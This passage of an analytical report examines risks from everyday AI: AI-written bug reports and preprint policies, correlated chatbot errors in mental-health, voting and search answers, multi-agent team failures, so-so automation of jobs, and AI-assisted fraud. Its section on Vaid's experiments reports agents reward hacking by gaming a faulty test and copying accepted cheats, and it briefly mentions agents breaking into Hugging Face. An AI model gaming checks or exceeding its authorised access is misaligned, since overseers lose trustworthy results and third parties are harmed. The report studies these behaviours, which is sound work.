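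*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, people other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for differences between contributors. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate was below 30 per cent. It was already only about 50 per cent for this group in early 2024, before the AI tools arrived, so AI cannot explain the whole difference between them and other contributors.

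### Fees, identities, limits and AI reviewers

A refundable deposit would discourage people from sending reports they have little reason to believe. Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 and a chatbot's guess has a 2 per cent chance of being right. Sending the guess is worth $20 on average, so anyone with a spare minute has a reason to send it. If the project asks for a $50 deposit and returns it only when the flaw is real, sending the same guess loses $29 on average. A researcher who is right half the time still gains $475 on average, so the deposit works like one of Spence's signals.

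Stenberg rejected a refundable deposit for curl because international payments and refunds would create more work and some people with genuine findings would not pay. Dropping the reward was simpler, but its effect is hard to judge because AI tools improved at about the same time. Neither measure would have done much to reduce the number of accurate reports in 2026. The deposit, for example, would have been refunded to anyone who reported a real flaw.

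Reputation and identity deter bad submissions only when people have something to lose. HackerOne lowers the scores of users who send bad reports, but a user with a new account has no score worth protecting and can open another. Scientists usually publish under their own names, so a ban hurts them more. Since May 2026, arXiv has threatened authors with a one-year ban if they plainly did not check what an AI wrote. According to 404 Media, the evidence might be a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, or a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) approved of the penalty but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. The penalty also catches only careless authors. Invented references are still rare, though a study reported by The Next Web found them in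 one paper in 277 in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

Stricter identity checks make it harder for newcomers to submit papers. An email address from a reputable institution used to be enough to submit a first paper to arXiv. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that since January 2026, first-time authors have also needed an endorsement from an established author in the same field. This should stop some fraud, but a capable outsider who knows nobody in the field may have trouble finding an endorser.

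Limits on submissions protect checkers without requiring them to judge anything. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026). On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Contaldi found no visible drop in submissions in the first three weeks. Two-thirds of the growth in mathematics papers had come from an increase in the number of authors, most of whom submitted only one or two papers. In September, at most 23.5 per cent of mathematics papers had an author with three or more papers that month, so the limit could not have affected the rest.

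AI reviewers are the only remedy whose capacity can grow as fast as submissions. They are most useful for finding problems that a person or a test can confirm. They are riskier as the sole judge of a paper, partly because authors can run the same software on their drafts and revise until it reports no more problems. An AI reviewer may also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the paper. A person still needs to check the result, as curl's one completely wrong report in November shows. It recommended replacing correct code with a change that would have created the vulnerability it described, and the maintainers rejected it.

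## Errors repeated across many users and many AI agents

Curl's maintainers read the scanner's advice before acting on it, so they could reject the bad advice. Most people who ask a chatbot a question have no expert to check the answer, and a popular chatbot answers so many questions that even rare mistakes affect many people.

### Small rates and very large numbers

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Çelebi (2025) reported in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the two shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

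These figures count people in distress, not errors by ChatGPT. ChatGPT did not necessarily cause the distress, since any 800 million people will include many in crisis. The number of errors depends on how often it answers these people badly. In a test using deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 9 per cent of the new model's answers fell short of OpenAI's standard. The rate in ordinary use should be lower, but if only 1 per cent of those 1.2 million people received a bad answer, that would still be 12,000 people every week.

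The estimates are also sensitive to small errors because the signs are so rare. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand, it would flag about 800,000 people, more than the estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI warns that its figures may change significantly as its methods improve.

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary factual errors in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above many search results. The start-up Oumi tested them for *The New York Times* with 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a standard set of short factual questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85 per cent of the summaries were correct in October 2025 and 91 per cent in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model.

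Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year. TechSpot estimated that Google's AI summaries give more than 57 million wrong answers an hour, while Chandler's *Google AI Overviews* (2026) estimated 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour. TechSpot's figure assumes that every search produces a summary, but *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (The Deep View, 2026) points out that not every search does. Real searches also differ from test questions, and Google says the study has "serious holes". Even if the true number were a tenth of the lower estimate, it would be more than two million wrong answers an hour. Most of them probably do little harm, since errors about facts such as a footballer's birthday rarely matter.

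A wrong answer about voting can matter much more, because a voter who misses a deadline may be unable to vote. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit had researchers put common questions to seven AI chatbots and search tools. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that 13.9 per cent of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Only 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day. Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

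The researchers ran part of the test behind Claude's figure through an interface for software developers, where Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that the nonprofit compared Claude's answers from this interface with those from the website and found them similar. That weakens the objection, although the nonprofit made the comparison itself.

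Measured error rates also depend heavily on the choice of test. In May, Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a Forum AI study in which nearly 36 per cent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. The two studies used different questions and chatbots, so the lower figure in October doesn't show that chatbots had improved.

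### Compared with what people would do otherwise

People make mistakes too, so an error rate of 14 per cent may be less bad than it sounds. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that few voters will spend hours in a county clerk's office researching their options. A year earlier, Velez would have recommended an ordinary internet search, but now thought the AI tools were becoming more accurate.

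NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Caulfield, an expert NPR consulted, said that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a traditional search engine. This comparison is Caulfield's impression, not a measurement of how well students do.

Oumi's test and the voting test had no such human comparison either, so they can't show whether AI has increased the number of people who believe something false. Suppose 20 per cent of voters who look up the rules themselves get them wrong. A chatbot that is wrong 14 per cent of the time would spare 6 voters in 100 a mistake. But if most voters would have found the county's official page, and only 2 per cent would have got the rules wrong, the chatbot makes mistakes seven times as common.

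### One mistake made a million times

Even if people and a chatbot are wrong equally often, their mistakes can be distributed very differently. Suppose a million people ask when voter registration closes, and each answer has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. A million independent advisers and one model that gives everyone the same answer would both mislead 20,000 people on average. The advisers would mislead about that many every time, while the model would usually mislead nobody but would mislead all one million people 2 per cent of the time.

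Most real cases are somewhere in between. Statisticians describe them with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if everyone is right or wrong together. For N people with an error rate of p, the standard deviation of the number of wrong answers is

√(N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]).

In the example, this is 140 people when ρ is 0 and 140,000 when ρ is 1. With a correlation of only 0.01, it is about 14,000. Two users comparing their experiences would not notice a correlation this weak, but it makes the total a hundred times less predictable than it would be with no correlation.

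Shared errors are worse than independent ones when harm grows faster than the number of mistakes. If each wrong answer wastes one person's afternoon, the expected loss is the same either way. But twenty thousand misinformed voters in one close district might change a result, while the same number scattered across a country hardly ever will. In one answer from the voting test, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. If it gave everyone that answer, the voters it misled would all be in the same district.

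Errors can also affect mainly one group of users. When the researchers asked in Spanish about voting, 32 per cent of the attempts produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 per cent for the same questions in English.

People who use the same model don't always get the same mistakes, though. A chatbot can word the same answer differently or consult different web pages for different users. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes an MIT project studying what chatbots tell voters. People also ask different questions. If a million people ask a million unrelated questions, a model with a 2 per cent error rate will get about 20,000 of them wrong, as would separate advisers with the same error rate.

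In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. Ali found no detectable pattern when the model's answers were drawn independently, but did find one when all the questions shared a random seed (a number that fixes the model's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. A mistake about voter registration is therefore no reason to expect one about medicine, unless something links the two answers. The instructions a company gives its chatbot before every conversation might link them, but Ali did not test those.

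### When different models make the same mistake

Spreading users across several models would protect them if the models made mistakes independently. With five such models, the chance that at least one has the deadline wrong rises to almost 10 per cent, but one wrong model would mislead only a fifth of the users.

Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one collection of multiple-choice tests and 71 on another. Each question in the second collection had three wrong options, so two models that picked wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. Actual agreement was substantially higher, reaching 97 per cent between two closely related models from Meta. Models from the same developer tended to agree more, and so did more accurate models.

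One-third is a low threshold, because a good exam question has a wrong option that tempts nearly everyone. More accurate models may agree more often simply because the questions they still miss have the most tempting wrong options. So the overlap doesn't prove that the models learned the same falsehoods from the same text. But whatever the reason for a shared error, asking the second model won't help a user catch it.

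A test on Colombian law shows how much shared errors limit the value of second opinions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time but erred independently, their majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but a user would have had no way of knowing which one.

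Multiple-choice tests can't show how alike models are when they answer freely. Similar behaviour can cause trouble even when no single choice is wrong, as an experiment with groups of nine agents shows. Each agent could request option A, request option B, or wait. A group finished all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents requested A and at least two requested B.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) compared groups whose members all saw the same number in their instructions with groups whose members each saw a different one. The different numbers hardly changed how many agents chose A overall (158 of 216 compared with 160), but they mixed the choices within each group, and nine of the 24 groups finished every job. As with the million voters, the average didn't show this difference.

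### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Agents can also acquire bad behaviour by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Vaid recorded the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code merely to pass the test. An agent could honestly submit a correct program that failed or report the fault, or it could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer the test expected.

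When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared file of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Some agents started cheating without a teammate's example. When a sentence explained that the check would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated before they had seen anyone else's work, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

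Rejecting the cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may act as permission, and that any cheat that passes the test shows other agents how to do it. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission, but other agents can still see the method.

In larger networks, each of 256 agents saw the work of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11 per cent in the next round to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

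The habit of cheating was less durable than these figures suggest. On a second problem, every agent in the networks followed the rule. In another experiment, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty file. Starting a fresh conversation removed most of the effect: when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent.

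Cheating also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that other researchers found an older Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so which models cheat more may depend on the task. Four-fifths of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and all of them faced a test that no honest program could pass. The experiments therefore show how easily cheating can spread when honest work fails, but they do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

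### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A team of agents can also do worse than a single agent without any agent cheating. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases for no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost $1,445 per patient.

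In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's programs did. The gap was 1 and 5 points for the two least capable models. But more capable models didn't have larger gaps on every task. When the task was to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, 3 points.

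Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Each programmer concentrated on its own part, so teams were less likely to test the finished program on patient data. Teams were also less likely to fix harm they found. Whether any agent tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84 per cent of the average gap on the sepsis task.

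That figure comes from a statistical analysis of the agents' actions, as labelled by another Claude model, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed one behaviour at a time would be. The explanation also fitted the news task less well.

Among the remedies tested, having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part of it, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined this with a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing the work. On the sepsis task, these teams caught about 32 percentage points more cases than ordinary teams, and slightly more than single agents did. Some of this gain came from greater caution, which also means treating more patients and spending more money.

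### Agents working for different people

The members of these teams at least had the same task. Agents that serve different people may also have to share a budget or a calendar. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this in four simulated settings. They compared one agent serving everybody with a team that had a separate agent for each user.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent reached 64 per cent of the best possible result, while separate agents that could message each other reached 30 per cent. Larger teams also had more agents that did nothing. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

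In another setting, agents placed a group food order or booked a trip together, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. Separate agents honoured the request about half as often as a single agent did. Somebody had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the final order, but in a third to a half of cases it had not reached that agent before the order went through. Preventing agents from ordering while they had unread messages turned 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed attempts into successes, compared with 46 per cent when the attempts were simply run again.

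No single remedy worked everywhere. Putting one agent in charge helped greatly with the computing budget but hardly at all with the group orders. At a simulated clinic, three clear instructions on how to book urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5's teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, well above the single agent's 84.3 per cent. Separate agents therefore don't always do worse than a single agent, but someone has to write rules that suit the setting.

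Groups of agents have also done harm outside simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a security task broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### When a shared system is easier to correct

A company can correct a chatbot for all its users at once, whereas someone would have to retrain each of a thousand human advisers who gave bad advice. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update reduced the rate of answers that fell short of its standards in mental health conversations by 65 to 80 per cent.

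Central correction is a clear advantage when people agree on the right answer, as with a registration deadline. But the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. When experts disagree, a central correction replaces a variety of judgements with the company's choice.

An update can also make something worse for everyone. The Decoder reported that when Google upgraded its search summaries, they became more accurate, but the share of correct answers that users could not verify from the linked pages rose from 37 to 56 per cent. The share of all summaries that were both correct and verifiable therefore fell from about 54 to 40 per cent, and users had a harder time catching wrong answers.

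Someone also has to notice the mistake. Two neighbours who hear different deadlines from two advisers know that at least one is wrong, but if both get the same wrong date from the same chatbot, they feel reassured because their answers match. A mistake that affects a million people may attract attention sooner than a million separate mistakes, but only if its effects are visible.

A correction does less good the later it comes. If a chatbot gives 100,000 people a day the wrong deadline and the company fixes the error after three days, 300,000 people will already have the wrong date, and the fix will help them only if they ask again in time to meet the real one.

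Timing mattered for Vaid's agents too. After a teammate warned them about a cheat, 20 per cent cheated if the system had not yet marked it as accepted, compared with 82 per cent if it had. Announcing that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

A shared system is easiest to correct when someone can check its answers against an independent source before people act on them. Election offices publish registration deadlines in advance, so a company could check its chatbot's answers for every district before registration closes. It can't do the same for advice whose results take years to appear. For that kind of advice, separate human advisers would be slower to correct but less likely to have all made the same mistake.

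## Automation that replaces workers without doing the job much better

A company may replace its human advisers with a chatbot that is no better but costs slightly less. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call machines like this "so-so" technologies. Such technologies save an employer just enough to be worth buying, so people lose work while the economy gains very little.

### Why a small saving is worse for workers than a large one

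Acemoglu and Restrepo argue in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) that automation changes the demand for labour in two opposite ways. People lose work when machines take over their tasks, which is called the displacement effect. The productivity effect comes from lower costs, which let companies cut prices, sell more and hire more people for the tasks that machines can't do. So-so automation has the full displacement effect but hardly any productivity effect.

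Suppose a company employs 1,000 people on equal pay and has no other costs. Software takes over the work of 50 of them, who account for 5 per cent of the company's costs. If the software is 3 per cent cheaper than the workers, total costs fall by 0.15 per cent. If it is 60 per cent cheaper, they fall by 3 per cent.

Suppose also that competition forces the company to pass the whole saving on to its customers, and that sales rise by 1 per cent for every 1 per cent off the price. With the so-so software, sales rise by 0.15 per cent, so the company needs 0.15 per cent more of the work its other 950 employees do, which adds about 1.4 jobs. With the excellent software, sales rise by 3 per cent, which adds 28.5 jobs. Both programs displace 50 people, but the net loss is about 48.6 jobs with the so-so software and 21.5 with the excellent software.

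If sales rise by 2 per cent for every 1 per cent cut in price, the excellent software creates 57 jobs, more than it displaces, while the so-so software creates only about 3. Customers or owners might instead spend the savings elsewhere and create jobs there, but the excellent software gives them 20 times as much to spend as the so-so software does.

A technology can do poor work without being so-so in this sense. Software that writes duller product descriptions than a copywriter, but at a thirtieth of the price, may still save a lot of money. How much it saves depends on what the company spends on supervision and corrections and how much business it loses. Customers may also wait longer or get worse answers, and these losses don't appear in the company's accounts.

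### Customer service

In customer service, the saving from automation depends heavily on how often a person has to redo the AI's work. Suppose a human agent costs $5 per conversation and an AI agent costs $1. If a person has to redo 20 per cent of the AI's conversations, the average cost is $2, a saving of 60 per cent. If a person has to redo 77 per cent, the average cost is $4.85, a saving of 3 per cent.

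The best evidence on quality comes from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment from August 2024 with 647 customer service workers and about 681,000 conversations. Randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent that handled simple requests, while the others handled everything themselves. Only 5.8 per cent of conversations were simple enough for the AI, and workers took over in 65 per cent of the conversations it started.

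Simple conversations became 16.8 per cent shorter, and customers were no more likely to contact the company again about the same problem. But customers rated these conversations 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Ratings fell by 0.86 points when the AI finished the conversation alone, although it seemed to solve problems as often as people did. The workers' other conversations became slightly shorter and got slightly better ratings, probably because the workers could give them more attention. Across all conversations, the average length fell by 3.2 per cent and ratings did not change significantly.

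These results look close to so-so automation, but the experiment did not measure costs, which may not fall just because conversations are shorter. It also tested a system that is now more than two years old.

Employers have cut fewer customer service jobs than many people expected. Gartner (2025), a research company, found that 20 per cent of customer service leaders had reduced staff because of AI, while 55 per cent had kept staffing stable and served more customers. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) put the share that had made cuts at 21 per cent a year later. The companies that made cuts had lost an average of 16.7 per cent of their agents over 18 months, which would be about 3.5 per cent of agents overall if all the companies were the same size. However, 45 per cent of the leaders reported a hiring freeze, which can shrink a workforce without layoffs.

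Some companies have reversed their cuts. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, but its chief executive admitted over a year later that the cost-cutting had gone too far. Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew 45 job cuts after its new AI service led to more calls to human staff. 虎嗅网's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes both cases and reports a survey of 600 human resources staff who had taken part in layoffs. In that survey, 54.6 per cent said AI layoffs had not been worthwhile because the AI needed more supervision than expected. Gartner's survey, which included companies that had made no cuts, found that only 7 per cent had rehired people.

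Acemoglu's example of a so-so technology, in an article from MIT Sloan, is Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant. The attempt caused delays and malfunctions, and Elon Musk later called it a mistake. Employers have a reason to bring people back after such obvious failures, but not when a machine reliably saves 3 per cent. The most typical so-so automation is therefore also the least likely to make the news.

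### Translation and freelance writing

Translators have fared worse. Many agencies now have a machine translate a text first and pay a freelancer to correct it. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, one large agency cut its rate for subtitles from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to this method. Translators say checking a machine's work thoroughly is harder than translating, and some of the most experienced refuse to do it.

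When an agency cuts a translator's rate by 70 per cent, part of its saving may come from lower hourly pay rather than from automation. If correcting machine-translated subtitles takes 60 per cent as long as translating from scratch, the work takes 40 per cent less time and the translator's hourly pay falls by half. Only the time saving is a gain in productivity. The pay cut moves money from the translator to the agency or its customers.

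Translators' share of American jobs is almost 20 per cent below its peak, and their typical wage is now below the average for the whole economy. Demand began to fall well before ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became an app in 2010, and found that translator employment was lower where people used it more. Its translations were often poor then. Translation seems to be an exception to the argument Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson make in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026) that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless to be useful. Many buyers only need the gist, and those who can't read the original may not notice the mistakes.

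*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) provides some direct evidence on cost for freelance work more broadly, using spending records from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses. Companies that had relied most on freelancing sites spent only 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from spending on those sites, while a less reliant group spent 30 cents more. Savings of 70 to 97 per cent would be too large to count as so-so automation.

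The true savings are probably smaller. The records cover payments to OpenAI and Anthropic but not to other AI companies, and they don't show the quality of the work or the time employees spent producing it. If $3 of AI and $50 of an employee's time replace a $100 article, the company saves 47 per cent, not 97. Some companies may also have stopped commissioning the work. But these hidden costs would have to be very large to reduce the saving to a few per cent.

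### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

In the most widely quoted count of AI layoffs, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs found 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the well over a million people US employers lay off in an ordinary month.

The count is too low in one respect. It includes only announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI, so it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman's own model of the overall effect estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June.

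But the count may also include layoffs that had little to do with automation. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is adopting AI. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks layoffs, has said that companies may be moving money from jobs to AI even where AI isn't doing the work. The firm's monthly count of announced job cuts blamed on AI fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable in those five months, so the figures must partly reflect the timing of a few large announcements or the reasons companies choose to give.

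Goldman estimates that AI could eventually displace one worker in 11, and its economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If companies wait for a recession again, the job losses counted in 2026 will be a poor guide to the eventual total, and many people will lose their jobs when new ones are hardest to find.

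### How much the missing job losses prove

Most studies that compare occupations more and less exposed to AI have found no clear difference in employment. However, Meng and Chen (2026) show in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that such studies could miss real job losses. American workers report that AI saves them between 1.4 and 2.2 per cent of their working hours. Even if employers turned all of that time into job cuts, the loss would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary ups and downs of employment.

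Meng and Chen therefore calculated how large a loss could have gone undetected. In one of their two main comparisons, employment could have fallen by up to about 0.39 per cent for each 1 per cent of working time spent using AI. If all the time saved had turned into job losses, employment would have fallen by 0.36 per cent. So the data are consistent with every hour saved becoming an hour of lost employment, but also with no loss at all. The calculation depends on assumptions about how AI use varies between occupations, which nobody has measured well.

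The evidence of harm is strongest for young workers. A Stanford study that Meng and Chen discuss found a 19 per cent employment gap for people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. But the gap shrinks after allowing for education, and part of it appeared before generative AI did. Similar gaps opened around the recessions of 2001 and 2008. In Denmark, a decline in employment among young workers was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged AI use, where one would expect it if AI were the cause.

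These comparisons between occupations cannot test the whole theory of so-so automation, which is about the balance between displacement and the productivity effect. They can detect displacement but not the full productivity effect, because they would miss any jobs that AI created equally in every occupation by making goods cheaper.

### Would better AI help workers?

So-so AI may improve after companies adopt it. A company that installs a chatbot to save 3 per cent can replace the underlying model a year later and perhaps save 60 per cent, without displacing more workers. The early adoption would then have been a step towards something more useful.

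However, better AI usually takes over more tasks as well. Suppose the excellent software in the earlier example can do the work of 200 people instead of 50, again at a 60 per cent saving. Costs fall by 12 per cent, and if sales rise by the same percentage, the company needs 96 more people for the remaining work. It ends up with 104 fewer jobs, more than twice the loss from the so-so software. An excellent technology is better for workers than a mediocre one that does the same tasks, but it may be worse if it does many more. Something similar happened to translators, whose numbers grew more slowly after Google Translate and fell markedly as AI translation improved.

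Lower prices help workers only if the extra demand includes work for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that employment can rise when AI makes workers more productive, if demand for what they produce grows at least as fast as their productivity. People now have far more text translated than they could have paid a translator for, but machines do most of the additional work.

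New tasks can also make up for lost ones. More than half of the customer service leaders in Gartner's 2026 survey had hired specialists to support AI. Goldman estimates that employment in construction linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, although those jobs end when the buildings are finished. Enough new tasks may not appear, and displaced workers may not be able to do them. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of employment in the three decades before their 2019 paper to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and slower growth in productivity.

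*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes how even very profitable automation could go too far. Suppose ten equal companies sell to each other's workers. One automates jobs that paid $100 in wages, and the displaced workers spend $100 less, spread evenly across all ten. The company saves $100 but loses only $10 of sales, so each company has a reason to automate even if all ten would be better off holding back. The problem shrinks if displaced workers soon find jobs that pay as well, and the paper proposes a tax on automation that could fund their retraining.

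Economists also can't use the theory to predict which technologies will remain so-so. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want governments to encourage "pro-worker" AI, which makes human skills more valuable, but the economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone knows which technologies qualify. The same program can assist a skilled translator at one agency and replace one at another.

### What would show that AI in a given job is so-so

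Identifying so-so automation first requires knowing the full cost of a finished piece of work before and after the change. In customer service, this is the cost per solved problem, including AI fees, human supervision and repeat calls. It also requires a separate record of hourly pay, so that a pay cut does not look like a productivity gain.

We would also need a measure of quality that the employer can't improve just by finishing the work faster. Customers' ratings help, but they partly reflect whether people like talking to a machine. In a Gartner survey (2026), 87 per cent of customers said that companies using AI for customer service must offer access to a person. A better measure might be whether the problem stayed solved a month later, or how much more customers would pay for human service.

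Finally, one would need to track prices, sales, and employment in the automated job, the rest of the company and its suppliers. AI in a job is so-so if it reduces the number of people doing that job but barely lowers the full cost of equally good work. Prices and sales should then hardly change, and few jobs should appear elsewhere.

No study described here has all of these measurements. The Taobao experiment measured quality but not cost or job losses, while Ramp's records show spending but not quality. A company with many call centres could measure all of them by introducing AI at randomly chosen centres and tracking the results for a year or two. It would need to repeat the comparison whenever it changed the model, since an AI that saves 3 per cent this year may save far more the next.

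## Fraud, persuasion and the slow route to catastrophe

Cheap AI can influence criminals' decisions even more than employers', because it makes some previously unprofitable crimes profitable. Fraud is far less severe than an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. But ordinary AI might contribute to such a catastrophe if people misuse it deliberately, or if its smaller harms build up until societies can no longer cope.

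### Why tailored fraud used to spare small victims

Marcus expected criminals to use AI to send more fraudulent messages. Carlini (2025) argues in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that they will also choose different victims. Most fraudulent emails are crude because the same text goes to everybody. A message that seems to come from the victim's bank or boss works much better, but researching the victim first takes hours or days. That effort has only been worthwhile for victims with a lot to lose.

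Suppose a tailored fraud takes a person eight hours to prepare, at $25 an hour, and one attempt in 20 succeeds. Each attempt costs $200, so each success costs $4,000, and the fraudster loses money on anyone with less than that to steal. Suppose software can make an attempt for 50 cents but succeeds only once in 100 times. Each success then costs $50. Although the software succeeds only a fifth as often as the person, it makes it profitable to target people with an eightieth as much to lose.

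This threat doesn't depend on brilliant AI, because a lower cost can make up for a lower success rate. Carlini, a security researcher, thought the models of early 2025 were nearly good enough for it, whereas mass unemployment would require considerably better ones. Software also removes a moral obstacle, since few people are ruthless enough to spend all day talking pensioners out of their savings.

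### What the fraud figures show

The FBI's annual report on internet crime for 2025 was the first to include a section on AI. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), 22,364 complaints involved AI, with losses of $893 million. Those losses were about 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion that Americans reported losing to all internet crime. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks the AI figure may be too low. Victims often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote to them. But some of these frauds would have succeeded without AI.

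The figures don't yet show a wave of small thefts. The average loss in the AI complaints was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints, and investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million in losses. But people who lose $50 seldom report it to the FBI, so these statistics are more likely to miss the small thefts Carlini predicts than larger ones.

Total reported losses rose by 26 per cent in 2025, and losses among people aged 60 and over rose by about 60 per cent, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. Even if all the AI-related losses were new that year, they would explain only about a fifth of the overall rise. Fraud ruins many people, but the total of $20.9 billion is less than 0.1 per cent of US national income. Fraud would have to grow enormously, or destroy trust in banks and payments, to threaten the economy.

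### A small model that persuades like a large one

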